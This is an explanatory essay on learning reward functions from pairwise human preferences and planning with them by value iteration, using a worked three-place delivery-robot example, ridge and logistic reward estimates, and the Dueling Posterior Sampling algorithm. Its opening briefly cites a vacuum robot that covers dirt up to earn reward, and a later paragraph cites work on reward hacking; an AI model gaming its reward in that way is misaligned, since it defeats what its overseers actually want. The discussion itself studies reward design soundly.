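# Learning readable reward functions from pairwise preferences and planning with them by value iteration

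## Rewards, values and comparisons: the background and the claim

Preference-based reinforcement learning methods train an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, from comparisons. A person looks at two stretches of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one, and the agent learns from the choice. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs more from people, because somebody has to write a reward function, which assigns a number to what the agent does at each step. The agent then learns to collect as much reward as it can.

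Writing a good rule of this kind is hard. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes a robotic vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera shows no more dirt, so it may cover the dirt up. Other rules are arbitrary. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues) cites a study of medical treatment that scored a patient's death at −60. It is hard to justify −60 over −600, but almost anyone can say which of two patients fared better.

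Some preference-based reinforcement learning methods use pairwise comparisons to infer a reward function that would explain them. In *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019) gave two reasons for this approach: the inferred rewards are fairly easy to interpret, and value iteration, a standard planning method, can turn them into behaviour. Readers need some background to judge those reasons, both on rewards and planning and on how a comparison could provide information about either.

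### Decision processes, policies and returns

Nearly all of this work uses the Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent is always in some state s and takes some action a. The dynamics, p(s′ | s, a), are the probabilities that the action leads to each possible next state s′. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. Each state and action also have a state-action reward r(s, a), a number for how good it is to take that action in that state, ignoring what happens afterwards. If there are few enough states and actions, one can list these numbers in a reward table.

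An episode of h steps produces a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. A piece of a trajectory is a segment. Adding up the rewards along the trajectory gives its return:

R(τ) = r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(sₕ, aₕ)

The same sum over a segment is called the partial return. Textbook definitions often multiply later rewards by a discount factor below 1. Methods that learn rewards from preferences generally don't, as Wirth and colleagues note, because the person comparing trajectories should not have to think about discounting. A sum over finitely many steps also doesn't need it.

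A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state or, when the episode has a fixed length, for each combination of state and time step. The dynamics may be random, so one policy can produce many trajectories. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

Consider a delivery robot in an office with three places: Dock, Corridor and Desk. It starts at Dock and has four steps. At each step it can wait or move one place on, except at Desk, where it can only wait. Nothing in its world is random. Suppose that its true rewards are 0 for waiting at Dock or Corridor, −1 for each move (battery and wear, say) and +3 for each step that it spends at Desk. The reward table then has five entries. Four trajectories will come up again and again:

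| Trajectory | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wait (0) | wait (0) | wait (0) | wait (0) | 0 |
| B | move (−1) | move (−1) | stay at Desk (+3) | stay at Desk (+3) | 4 |
| C | move (−1) | wait (0) | move (−1) | stay at Desk (+3) | 1 |
| D | wait (0) | move (−1) | move (−1) | stay at Desk (+3) | 1 |

The robot can produce eleven trajectories, and B is the best of them. Seven do worse than A, which never leaves Dock, because in each of those seven the robot loses reward for moving and never spends a step at Desk.

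### Value iteration

With eleven trajectories one can find the best by inspection. That stops working very quickly as problems grow, and value iteration is the standard way round it. The idea is to work out the best achievable return from every state, starting from the end of the episode and going backwards one step at a time. Write Vₖ(s) for the value of state s with k steps left. With no steps left there is nothing more to earn, so V₀(s) = 0 everywhere. After that:

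Vₖ(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) · Vₖ₋₁(s′) ]

In words: for each action, take its immediate reward and add the expected value of wherever it leads, with one step fewer to go. The best of these totals is the value of the state, and the action that achieves it is the one to take. For the robot, four sweeps give:

| Steps left | Desk | Corridor | Dock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
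| 3 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 4 |

The Dock column shows how the best action depends on the number of steps left. With one step left, moving gives a reward of −1 and waiting gives 0, so the robot should wait. With two left, moving would take it to Corridor with one step to go, for a total of −1 + 0 = −1, so waiting is still better. With three left, moving is better because it gives −1 + 2 = 1, while waiting gives 0. With all four left, moving gives −1 + 5 = 4 and waiting gives 0 + 1 = 1. The robot should therefore move at once, and if it keeps taking the best action it produces trajectory B.

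The immediate reward for moving from Dock is −1, lower than the 0 for waiting, but moving is still the right action because of the later rewards it makes possible. Reward and value are different quantities and can rank the same two actions in opposite orders. Much of the difficulty in interpreting a learned reward comes from not knowing which of the two its numbers represent.

Value iteration also takes little computation. The robot has 256 deterministic policies (two choices at each of two places at each of four time steps), but the calculation above needed only 20 one-step look-aheads, one for each of five state-action pairs in each of four sweeps. For problems with no fixed end, the usual version adds a discount factor and repeats the sweep until the values converge. Both versions require complete knowledge of the rewards and the dynamics.

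### From returns to preferences

Now suppose that nobody has written the reward table down. A person watches two trajectories, X and Y, and reports which is better. To learn anything about rewards from the report, one needs a preference model, an assumed rule that links hidden rewards to the probability of each answer. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate sports teams from the results of matches. In its logistic form, the probability that the person prefers X to Y is:

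P(X ≻ Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(X) − R(Y)) / c))

Here c is a positive constant, the "temperature", which controls how noisy the person's answers are. The formula depends only on the difference between the two returns. If the difference is zero, the person is equally likely to choose either option. As it grows, the probability that they choose the option with the higher return approaches 1.

B and C have returns of 4 and 1, so with c = 1 the person prefers B to C with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻³), or about 0.95. C's return is only one point higher than A's, so the person prefers C to A with probability about 0.73. C and D both return 1, so the person is equally likely to prefer either. These probabilities depend strongly on the temperature c. At c = 10, the probability of preferring B to C drops to about 0.57, barely better than chance, and at c = 0.001 the person almost never errs. Novoseller and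 colleagues simulated people across that range in two of their three test environments.

The logistic curve is one of several options. In a noiseless model, the person always chooses the trajectory with the higher return. In a linear model, the probability of choosing a trajectory rises linearly with the difference in returns, within limits that keep it between 0 and 1. Novoseller and colleagues used the linear model for their proofs because it makes the mathematics tractable. These models all assume that every trajectory has a hidden utility equal to the sum of its state-action rewards, and that the probability of a given answer depends only on the difference between two such sums. The same paper states both assumptions explicitly.

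Both assumptions are still in use. *PrefO2O*, an October 2026 paper on transferring learned preferences to new tasks, assigns a reward to each state-action pair, sums the rewards over a segment and fits them to people's choices with the Bradley–Terry formula.

 The annotators in *PrefO2O* (2026) may also declare a tie, an answer that Novoseller and colleagues left out.

### Three ways to learn from the comparisons

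A comparison of two whole trajectories provides little information. It is often a single bit, it rates each trajectory only relative to the other, and it doesn't show which actions made the difference. Working out which states and actions are responsible is the credit assignment problem. Wirth and colleagues sort existing methods into three families, which differ in what they learn and therefore in how they handle this problem.

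Policy search looks for a policy that fits the comparisons, without learning rewards. One method in the survey keeps a probability distribution over policies and favours those whose trajectories lie close to the ones people liked. This requires a sensible measure of distance between trajectories, which is hard to find in many domains. Another method compares policies in pairs and ranks them by how often people prefer their trajectories. It needs no distance measure, but it must collect new comparisons for every new pair of policies because it cannot reuse old ones. Work on policy search continues. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) describes contrastive preference learning, which rewrites the Bradley–Terry formula in terms of the policy alone and then fits the policy directly.

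Action ranking aims to predict which of two actions people would prefer in each state. In the version by Fürnkranz and colleagues, the learner picks a state, tries every action there, follows its current policy afterwards and compares the resulting trajectories. A ranking model trained on these comparisons then orders the actions in each state. For the robot at Dock with four steps left, the model would rank moving above waiting, without estimating how much better it is. Fürnkranz and colleagues see this as a sensible middle course. They argue that an agent can act well without exact utilities, but that a bare policy is too little because it names one action and gives no information about the alternatives.

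Their framework also allows for trajectories that people cannot rank. For example, one cancer therapy may control the tumour better but leave the patient less comfortable, and a doctor may decline to call either therapy superior. A method that gives every trajectory a numerical return treats every pair as comparable, because any two numbers are either equal or ordered.

The claim belongs to utility learning, which fits a numerical score to the comparisons and then looks for a policy that scores well. The score can be the long-term value of a state (5 for the robot at Corridor with three steps left), the return of a whole trajectory (4 for B), or the reward for a single state and action (−1 for a move). Of these, only the reward is an input to value iteration. As Wirth and colleagues point out, it also has the advantage of not depending on the dynamics. Adding a second corridor between Dock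 and Desk would mean recalculating the values in the table above for Dock and Corridor, but the rewards for a move and for a step at Desk could stay the same.

In the best-known example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a neural network to produce rewards, using people's choices between short segments of behavior as training data. Their agents learned Atari games and simulated robot locomotion with human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with the environment.

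### The claim

Novoseller and colleagues chose utility learning, explaining that it lets one "derive relatively-interpretable reward models and employ such methods as value iteration". They also said it may need less data than the other two families because it extracts more information from each observation. Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, likewise call direct policy learning potentially very inefficient. However, a method could need little data without learning anything readable.

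The paper mentions interpretability only in half a sentence of its survey of related work. Its experiments evaluate Dueling Posterior Sampling, an algorithm that learns rewards and dynamics together, by how much reward it collects. They don't test whether people can read a reward table, so the claim is better taken as a motivation than as a finding.

This motivation is plausible. Someone who has only the robot's policy can see that it moves twice and then stays put, but cannot tell whether it earns something for being at Desk or earns something for moving and has run out of places to go. The five numbers in the reward table are enough to tell which, and a reader could also use them to predict what the robot would do with three steps or with ten. The word "relatively" presumably means compared with a policy.

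Still, for the claim to hold for rewards learned from real people, four things have to be true.

The method assumes that people's preferences reflect summed rewards. Novoseller and colleagues ran their experiments with simulated people programmed to compare total rewards, with some noise, so the results are not evidence about how real people judge. Wirth and colleagues warn that the assumption fails easily when the person knows more than the state records. If the robot in trajectory C stops in Corridor and blocks a colleague with a trolley, an onlooker may well prefer D, but a table indexed only by place and action cannot represent the colleague. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* treats two preference models as mainstream, one based on summed rewards and a rival in which people judge how far each action falls short of the best one available.

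The comparisons must also contain enough information to recover the rewards. Suppose a person prefers B to A. The true table explains this, but so does a table that gives +1 for every move and nothing for being at Desk. Asking the person to compare B and C distinguishes the two tables. Both trajectories contain two moves, so the second table gives each a 0.5 probability of being preferred, while the true table gives one of them a probability of 0.95. The choice of pairs therefore matters a great deal, and *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) treats choosing informative pairs as a central difficulty of the field.

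How accurately the rewards must be recovered depends on how they will be used. Wirth and colleagues observe that it is enough to find a reward function with the same optimal policy as the true one. That standard is right for acting well, but it is much too weak if a person will read the rewards to infer what somebody wants, because very different reward tables can share an optimal policy. A learned reward can therefore satisfy the planning half of the claim but not the readability half.

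Planning with the learned rewards must also work. Value iteration plans exactly for the rewards and dynamics it is given, including any errors in them. Given the table that rewards moves, it would find six trajectories tied for best, each with two moves, and their true returns range from 4 down to −2. Wirth and colleagues say it is generally unclear how a good fit to the comparisons relates to a good policy, because the dynamics affect the policy but not the fit. Plain value iteration also sweeps over every state, which is infeasible for Atari screens, and Christiano and colleagues used policy-optimisation methods that need no model of the dynamics.

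Finally, a person has to be able to read the result. Five numbers are easy to read. The environments in Novoseller and colleagues' experiments had tables of 12 entries (a river with six states and two actions), 50 entries (randomly generated problems) and 300 entries (an underpowered car that must rock its way out of a valley, with position and speed each divided into ten bands). A neural network like the one Christiano and colleagues trained has no table to print. Even a table that is easy to read can omit the goal. In the car problem, the true reward is −1 at every step, so all 300 entries are the same. A person who read them would learn that each step is penalized, but not that the car should reach the hilltop, which matters only because the episode ends there.

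## How a preference between trajectories becomes a reward for each action

When a person prefers trajectory B to trajectory C, the learner gets one answer about eight steps of behaviour, but it must estimate a reward for every state-action pair. This credit assignment problem gets harder as episodes get longer. In the river environment that Novoseller and colleagues used, each episode lasts 50 steps, so one comparison of two episodes covers 100 steps. In their car problem, one comparison can cover 1,000 steps.

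Many reward tables are consistent with any one preference, so a credit assignment method needs a rule for choosing among them. That rule affects what a reader later finds in the chosen table.

### Trajectories as visit counts

If people judge by summed reward, the order of the steps doesn't matter. All that matters is how often each state-action pair occurs. Novoseller and colleagues therefore represent a trajectory by its visit counts, with one entry for each state-action pair. For three of the robot's trajectories the counts are:

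| | Wait at Dock | Move from Dock | Wait in Corridor | Move from Corridor | Stay at Desk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B minus C | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| C minus A | −4 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The row of counts is x(τ), and r is the reward table, listed in the same order. The return is their dot product, the sum of each count times its matching reward.

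R(τ) = r · x(τ)

For B this gives −1 − 1 + 2 × 3 = 4, as before. The preference models all depend on the difference between two returns, r · (x(B) − x(C)), so only the difference between the two rows matters. That difference is zero in both "move" columns because each trajectory contains both moves. Comparing B with C therefore gives no information about the rewards for moving, however many times the person does it.

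### Ridge regression

For comparison i, let xᵢ be the first trajectory's counts minus the second's, and let the label yᵢ be +½ if the person prefers the first trajectory and −½ if they prefer the second. Under the linear preference model, with rewards in suitable units, the average label equals the difference in returns, r · xᵢ. Each label is then a very noisy measurement of r · xᵢ, so least squares is a natural way to estimate r.

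Ordinary least squares fails when there are fewer independent comparisons than table entries, because infinitely many tables fit equally well. Ridge regression picks one of them by adding a penalty for large rewards. It minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − r · xᵢ)² + λ‖r‖²

where ‖r‖² is the sum of the squared rewards and λ is a positive constant. Setting the derivative to zero gives the estimate that Novoseller and colleagues use:

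r̂ = M⁻¹ Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, where M = λI + Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ

In the sum Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, a state-action pair gains credit when the preferred trajectory visits it more often than the other one does, and loses credit when the preferred trajectory visits it less often. The matrix M has a row and a column for each state-action pair (I is the identity matrix). Its entries show how strongly the comparisons test each pair and which pairs repeatedly appear together. Multiplying the sum by the inverse of M corrects for both.

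The same formula also has a Bayesian reading. Suppose that, before any comparisons, each reward has a bell-curve distribution centred on zero. After the comparisons, the rewards have a joint bell-curve distribution centred on r̂, with a covariance matrix proportional to M⁻¹. The diagonal of this posterior covariance gives the remaining uncertainty about each reward, and the other entries show which rewards have correlated errors. For their proofs, Novoseller and colleagues multiply the covariance by a conservative factor that grows with the data, but they dropped this factor in their simulations because it made the learner explore too much.

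### Two comparisons for the robot

Suppose that the person prefers B to C and C to A, both of which agree with the true returns of 4, 1 and 0. Set λ to 1. The two difference rows have a dot product of zero, so the matrix algebra reduces to something one can do by hand. Each comparison contributes its own row, multiplied by ½ and divided by one plus the sum of the row's squares. The multiplier is 1/6 for B over C and 1/42 for C over A. Adding the two contributions gives:

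| State and action | True reward | Estimate | Remaining variance (1 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at Dock | 0 | −0.095 | 0.24 |
| Move from Dock | −1 | +0.024 | 0.95 |
| Wait in Corridor | 0 | −0.143 | 0.62 |
| Move from Corridor | −1 | +0.024 | 0.95 |
| Stay at Desk | +3 | +0.190 | 0.62 |

The estimates are small mostly because they are in the labels' units. The robot's returns span six points, so the difference between two returns can range from −6 to 6, and the linear model has to fit that range into probabilities between 0 and 1. This scales the true rewards to at most a twelfth of their original size, or 0.25 for a step at Desk and −0.083 for a move.

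The regression gives both moves positive rewards when they should be negative. The only evidence about the moves is the preference for C over A, and C also contains a wait in Corridor and a step at Desk. The preference doesn't show which of these four steps the person liked, so the regression gives each the same credit. The moves therefore receive some of the credit that belongs to Desk. The wait in Corridor receives the same share, but the preference for B over C then subtracts more than that.

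The estimate also gets the margins wrong, because a label records only which trajectory the person preferred, not by how much. It makes C better than A by 0.48 and B better than C by 0.33, although the true gaps are 1 and 3.

A planner that uses this table will still do well. Starting at Dock with four steps, it correctly chooses trajectory B. But a person reading the table would conclude that the robot's owner likes it to move around, and would make bad predictions. For example, with two steps left at Dock, two moves have a higher estimated return than two waits (+0.048 versus −0.190), but their true returns are −2 and 0 respectively.

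The variances give the reader some protection. The two moves keep 95% of their initial variance, so the data have told the learner almost nothing about them, and a table printed with its error bars would make that plain. The off-diagonal entries add something subtler. B over C tests only the difference between staying at Desk and waiting in Corridor. The variance of that difference has fallen from 2 to 0.67, while the variance of their sum has barely moved, from 2 to 1.81. The learner has a fair idea of how much better Desk is than Corridor and very little idea of how good either is. (Because every trajectory has four steps, some of this uncertainty would survive any number of comparisons.)

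Adding the right comparisons can correct the signs. Suppose the person also prefers A to a trajectory that waits at Dock for three steps and then moves. The two differ by a single action, and the estimate for moving from Dock drops to −0.237. But the estimate for moving from Corridor rises to +0.105, because with a negative estimate for moving from Dock, more of the preference for C over A has to be attributed to the other entries. To correct Corridor too, the person has to compare a trajectory that moves once and then waits three times with one that moves, waits twice and moves again. If they prefer the first, the estimate for moving from Corridor becomes −0.145.

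All three of the new trajectories do worse than never leaving Dock. A learner optimizing its behavior is unlikely to produce them, so acting well conflicts with filling in the table. Novoseller and colleagues point out an extreme case in a technical appendix. In a world without randomness, a learner that has settled on the best policy produces the same trajectory twice. The difference row is then all zeros, so the comparison adds no information and any remaining errors in the table stay there.

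### Logistic and Gaussian-process versions

The positive moves may come from treating yes-or-no answers as measurements. The usual alternative is maximum likelihood under the logistic model, which chooses the rewards that make the person's answers most probable. Neural-network reward models generally use this objective.

The logistic model handles the size of a difference more sensibly than ridge regression. Ridge regression penalises a reward table for making B better than C by 5 when the label is only ½, even though the table has the order right. Under the logistic model, a bigger gap in the right direction always fits better. Each comparison changes the rewards in proportion to the probability that the current table gives to the wrong answer, so its effect shrinks as the gap grows.

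With only a few consistent answers, though, maximum likelihood has no solution. If a table ranks every compared pair correctly, doubling all its rewards makes the answers more probable, so the rewards can grow without limit. One has to add a prior, which gives Bayesian logistic regression. For the robot, with the prior variance and the temperature c both set to 1, the two comparisons give +0.106 for each move and +0.444 for Desk. The moves are still positive because the answers contain no evidence to separate them from Desk.

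Novoseller and colleagues also tried two methods based on Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a prior under which similar inputs have similar outputs. Here the inputs are state-action pairs, and a formula called a kernel sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance. In the car problem, evidence about one combination of position and speed can inform the estimates for neighbouring combinations, which helps a good deal when there are 300 entries to fill in. For the river and the random problems, they used a distance scale of zero, which switches the sharing off. For the car, they used a scale of 2 for position and speed and 0 for the action.

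Their Gaussian process regression simplifies the problem by treating each trajectory separately instead of using differences. It uses the label in place of the unknown return, with +½ for the preferred trajectory and −½ for the other. Trajectory C loses to B and beats A, so it appears in the data twice, with opposite labels. With sharing switched off and both variances set to 1, the estimated reward is +0.016 for the robot's moves and +0.161 for Desk.

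The Gaussian process preference model keeps the prior but replaces the stand-in returns with a proper model of preferences, such as the logistic model. Novoseller and colleagues consider this better justified in theory. The exact posterior is no longer Gaussian, so they approximate it with a Gaussian centred on the most probable table. Bayesian logistic regression is the special case with no information shared between neighbours.

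In the simulations, the choice made little difference to how much reward the learner collected. All the versions clearly beat an earlier preference-based algorithm, and the Gaussian process versions were often best, although the proofs cover only linear regression. Such results are weak evidence of readability, as the robot example shows. Three methods produce three tables that all lead to trajectory B, but all three have the wrong sign for the moves.

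### Giving some steps more weight

Counting every step equally is an assumption about where credit should go, and it becomes weak when a neural network replaces the table and each comparison involves dozens of slightly different states that may never recur. In *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) plotted the rewards learned by standard logistic training for a simulated robot arm closing a box. The learned rewards were almost constant within a segment, while the true rewards varied strongly. On another task, more than 40% of steps had a true reward below 0.05, but the learned rewards clustered around 0.4 to 0.5.

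They blame the training objective, which they say stops pushing two segments apart once the preferred one has the higher sum. This overstates the effect, because the push is still at half its maximum when the sums are equal and fades only gradually as the preferred segment's lead grows. But the objective for a single comparison depends only on the two sums, so it doesn't favour any particular way of dividing a sum among the steps.

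Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, try to supply the missing information. They start from psychological research suggesting that people who evaluate behaviour attend to only a few moments of it. They guess that these moments are the most useful for predicting what happened next. To find them, they train a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the states and actions so far. The network is a transformer, so for each prediction it computes attention weights, which determine how much each earlier step contributes. They average these weights over the network's layers to estimate each step's importance.

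The method, Hindsight PRIOR, then adds up the current reward estimates over a segment and divides the total among the steps in proportion to their importance. The reward network trains on the usual logistic objective plus a penalty for predicted rewards that differ from these shares.

Verma and Metcalf tested this on simulated arm and locomotion tasks against four existing methods. Its average normalised success rate on the arm tasks was 0.66, against 0.53 to 0.56 for the others. Its normalised return on the locomotion tasks was 0.59, against 0.48 to 0.55. In a window-opening task, Hindsight PRIOR with 20% of the labels wrong did better than PEBBLE, the method it builds on, with none wrong. Dividing the total equally among the steps did only about as well as PEBBLE, so the attention weights contribute something. But they cannot replace the preferences, since the agent learned nothing when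 the penalty was large enough to dominate the logistic objective.

The labels came from a program that compared summed hand-written rewards, so these results don't show that the world model attends to what people attend to. The weights must have helped because they were a useful guide to those rewards. Verma and Metcalf list the assumption about people as a limitation and leave it to future work.

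The rewards can also be hard to interpret because attention weights are never negative, so every step's target has the same sign as the segment's total. In trajectory B the total is positive, so the targets for the two moves are positive too. The preference data can move the learned rewards away from these targets, but the penalty favours the same error that ridge regression produced in the robot example. This problem arises for any action that should have a negative reward but helps lead to a good result.

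Gao and colleagues instead take the weights from an expert demonstration. Their method matches each step in a segment to the most similar step in the demonstration and gives closer matches more weight. It then applies the logistic model to the weighted sum of rewards. With 200 simulated labels and one demonstration, the success rate rose from 2% to 41% at closing the box and from 23% to 75% at a sweeping task. A task that standard training already solved 95% of the time gained only three percentage points. When they used the same weights as shares of a total, as Hindsight PRIOR does, success at sweeping was only 37%. They suspect that the extra penalty conflicts with the preference objective.

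In a small test with 200 labels from real annotators, their method succeeded on 56% and 70% of attempts at two tasks, against 19% and 39% for an earlier transformer-based method. The learned rewards also followed the true curve much more closely. But these rewards no longer have a simple meaning, because a step's weight depends on the other steps in its segment. The same action in the same state can count heavily in one segment and hardly at all in another. Value iteration adds up unweighted rewards, so it would maximize a different quantity from the one fitted to the preferences.

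### Importance as a guide for the reader

Zhang and Kashima (2023), in *Learning state importance for preference-based reinforcement learning*, instead use weights to learn which states are worth looking at. This makes a reward network easier to interpret because people can't inspect its output for every state, so they look at examples, and most states in most trajectories are uneventful.

One network turns each state into a list of features and another gives the state a weight. The reward is the weight multiplied by a learned linear score of the features, and the return is still the sum of these rewards. Training uses the logistic objective with two penalties. One pushes weights towards zero, on the assumption that only a few states matter to a preference. The other discourages sudden changes between neighbouring steps, since important events usually last for several. Zhang and Kashima increase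 the penalties gradually because applying them at full strength from the start drove nearly all the weights to zero.

Zhang and Kashima examined the results on BeamRider, an Atari game in which a spacecraft shoots at enemies, using preferences simulated from the true game rewards. They took the state with the largest weight from each of 60 segments and sorted these states by eye. About three quarters were plausibly critical, such as an approaching enemy, an enemy exploding or, most often, the player losing a life. In the rest, the ship was flying or firing in empty space (17%) or the screen was only flickering (8%). The screen also flickers during explosions, which probably explains the weight on flickering. The weights also peaked when the life counter dropped, although the researchers would have preferred a peak when the missile hit.

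Two people judged 60 pictures from their own method, which is weak evidence, so they also devised a numerical test. They took expert demonstrations of four simulated locomotion tasks, deleted the supposedly important steps and trained an agent to imitate what remained. If the deleted steps mattered, the agent should do worse. Deleting 40% of the steps at random barely affected performance on three tasks and lowered it by about 10% on the fourth. Deleting steps by learned weight lowered performance on all four, and on three of them deleting 10% of the steps was enough for a significant drop.

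Zhang and Kashima also tried deleting the steps with the largest learned rewards, positive or negative, which had little effect on two of the tasks (the paper's text and figure caption differ on which two). They suggest that large rewards mark the completion of a task, not the decisions that lead to it. The office robot fits this description because its largest reward is at Desk, where it has no choice to make, while the decisions that matter happen at Dock and in Corridor. Someone who looks for the biggest numbers in a reward table could easily miss those decisions.

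The test probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The smoothness penalty makes high-weight steps occur in runs, so deleting them removes whole phases of the behaviour, whereas random deletion leaves neighbouring steps that an imitator can learn from. Deleting random runs of the same length would have been a fairer comparison.

The penalties reduced performance only slightly overall. Agents trained on these rewards beat agents trained on standard ones on 9 of 17 datasets and did clearly worse on 4. Zhang and Kashima think the method may do worse where the true reward changes at nearly every step, because few states are then unimportant.

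### Asking different questions, or doing without step rewards

Another option is to have people compare short segments, which makes credit assignment easier because fewer steps share the credit. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes this advantage but uses whole trajectories, because research on human judgement has found that people's choices between short segments do not follow summed rewards well. For example, if people were asked to compare one step of the robot moving with one step of it waiting at Dock, many would choose the move because of where it leads, and the learner would record moving as rewarding in itself. The paper attributes some of the noise in its results to the harder credit assignment that whole trajectories bring.

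*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) keeps trajectories whole but compares them at several points in time. Each comparison is about which trajectory did better from that step onwards, and ties are allowed. For B and C, the correct answers would be B at each of the first three steps and a tie at the fourth, when both robots are at Desk. These answers show when B has an advantage, which a single answer cannot do. The method also needs many more labels, since a group of ten trajectories has 45 pairs at every time point. Because the answers concern everything that follows a step, they are evidence about values, and the method uses them to train a value estimate and a policy without producing a reward table.

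Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, go further and argue that the trouble comes from scoring individual steps. Existing methods fit their scores to whole segments but then use them one step at a time, which training never tests. In their analysis, this mismatch badly damages credit assignment. PAWS therefore updates the policy with scores for entire segments, and they report that it consistently beats existing methods on simulated manipulation and locomotion. If they are right, a person reading a learned reward function and value iteration planning with it would both rely on its least reliable part, the scores for individual steps.

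## Planning with learned rewards by value iteration

Value iteration needs a reward for each state and action, the dynamics, and few enough states to sweep. The office robot's problem meets all three conditions, so the reward table that ridge regression produced from two comparisons can go straight into the calculation. Four sweeps give these values:

| Steps left | Desk | Corridor | Dock |
|---|---|---|---|
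| 1 | 0.190 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| 2 | 0.381 | 0.214 | 0.048 |
| 3 | 0.571 | 0.405 | 0.238 |
| 4 | 0.762 | 0.595 | 0.429 |

At Dock and in Corridor, the best action is now always to move. Under the true rewards, waiting is better in three cases: at Dock with one or two steps left, and in Corridor with one step left. A robot that starts at Dock with four steps never reaches any of these cases, so the table's wrong signs for the two moves do not reduce the true reward it earns in this office.

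### From reward errors to lost return

How bad could the plan get? Suppose that every learned reward is within e of the true one and that the dynamics are correct. Over h steps, any policy's expected return under the learned table differs from its true expected return by at most he. Write J for the true expected return and Ĵ for the one computed from the learned table. Let π* be the truly optimal policy and π̂ the policy that value iteration finds. Then:

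J(π*) ≤ Ĵ(π*) + he ≤ Ĵ(π̂) + he ≤ J(π̂) + 2he

The outer steps use the he limit, and the middle step holds because π̂ is the best policy under the learned table. The planned policy therefore loses at most 2he. It can lose exactly this much if one of two actions is truly better by 2e at every step but the learned table puts both at the midpoint. The two actions then tie, and if value iteration picks the worse one every time, the policy loses 2e per step, or 2he in total.

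The bound is too loose to be useful for the robot. On the scale of the preference labels, where the true rewards are a twelfth of their original size, the largest error in the table is 0.143, for waiting in Corridor. This gives a bound of 2 × 4 × 0.143, or 1.14, but the best and worst trajectories differ by only 0.5. The bound does show how the required accuracy grows with episode length. In the river environment's 50-step episodes, an error of 0.01 in each entry could reduce the return by 1.

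Errors in the dynamics can cause a larger loss. Suppose the learned dynamics misplace at most a fraction d of the probability for each state and action, and rewards span a range ρ. At each step, the predicted and actual trajectories then diverge with probability at most d, after which their rewards can differ by up to ρ on every remaining step. The same chain of inequalities gives an extra loss of up to dρh(h − 1), which grows with the square of the horizon.

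### Dueling Posterior Sampling

The robot's planner knew the dynamics and received its comparisons from outside. A learner in a new environment has to find out how the world works and choose which trajectories to show the person. Dueling Posterior Sampling, the algorithm that Novoseller and colleagues proposed, does both with value iteration as its inner step. Each round goes as follows:

1. Draw a complete set of dynamics at random from the learner's current beliefs about them.
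2. Draw a complete reward table from the posterior distribution over rewards.
3. Treat both draws as the truth and find the optimal policy by value iteration.
4. Repeat the first three steps with fresh draws to get another policy.
5. Run each policy for one episode and ask the person which trajectory is better.
6. Update the beliefs about the dynamics with the observed transitions, and the beliefs about the rewards with the preference.

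A Dirichlet distribution represents the beliefs about the dynamics for each state and action. It is a probability distribution over lists of probabilities, and updating it only requires counting. For the robot's move from Dock, if each of the three places has a starting count of 1, the estimated probability of reaching Corridor is 1/3. It rises to 2/4 after one successful move and to 11/13, or about 0.85, after ten. The starting count reflects a guess about the world. Novoseller and colleagues used 1 for the river and the random problems, but 0.0005 worked best for the car, because small counts give more weight to dynamics in which an action leads to only a few next states.

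Rewards are harder to estimate than transitions because the learner observes every transition but never observes a reward. The algorithm estimates the rewards with one of the regression or Gaussian-process methods for credit assignment.

A robot that always planned with its best estimate would keep producing trajectory B and learn nothing more about the penalty for moving. Planning with random draws avoids this. After the two comparisons, the estimated reward for moving from Dock is +0.024 with a variance of 0.95, so about 49% of draws are negative. Some of the sampled tables will have optimal policies that wait at Dock or stop in Corridor, and comparing those trajectories with B provides more evidence about the penalty.

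Sampling from the posterior also sets a sensible rate of exploration, because the probability of choosing a policy equals its posterior probability of being optimal. If policy B has a 70% chance of being best given the data, the algorithm chooses it in 70% of draws. The choices vary less as the posterior narrows, so exploration doesn't need a separate schedule.

Value iteration keeps this exploration directed over many steps. If a draw assigns a high reward to a distant state, value iteration carries that reward back through every state on the way, and the resulting policy heads toward that state for the whole episode. A learner that explores by taking an occasional random action would need a long run of lucky choices to reach it.

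### The regret guarantee

Novoseller and colleagues measure performance by regret, the expected return that the learner gives up by not following the optimal policy from the start. They count the losses of both policies in every pair. With S states, A actions and T steps of experience, they prove that with high probability the expected regret has the asymptotic rate

S√(2AT log A)

Because this grows with the square root of T, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

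The proof compares what the learner loses with what it learns. Take the squared expected loss of one policy in one comparison and divide it by the information that the comparison provides about which policy is optimal. In the long run this ratio is at most SA/2, so the learner can lose a lot only while it is learning a lot. The amount left to learn is limited too. There are A^(Sh) deterministic policies, and identifying the best one takes at most Sh log A units of information. Over N comparisons, the policy's total loss is then at most

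√(SA/2 × Sh log A × N) = S√(AT log A / 2), with T = Nh

Counting both policies doubles this and gives the stated rate. The result is asymptotic because the proof treats the dynamics as settled only in the limit.

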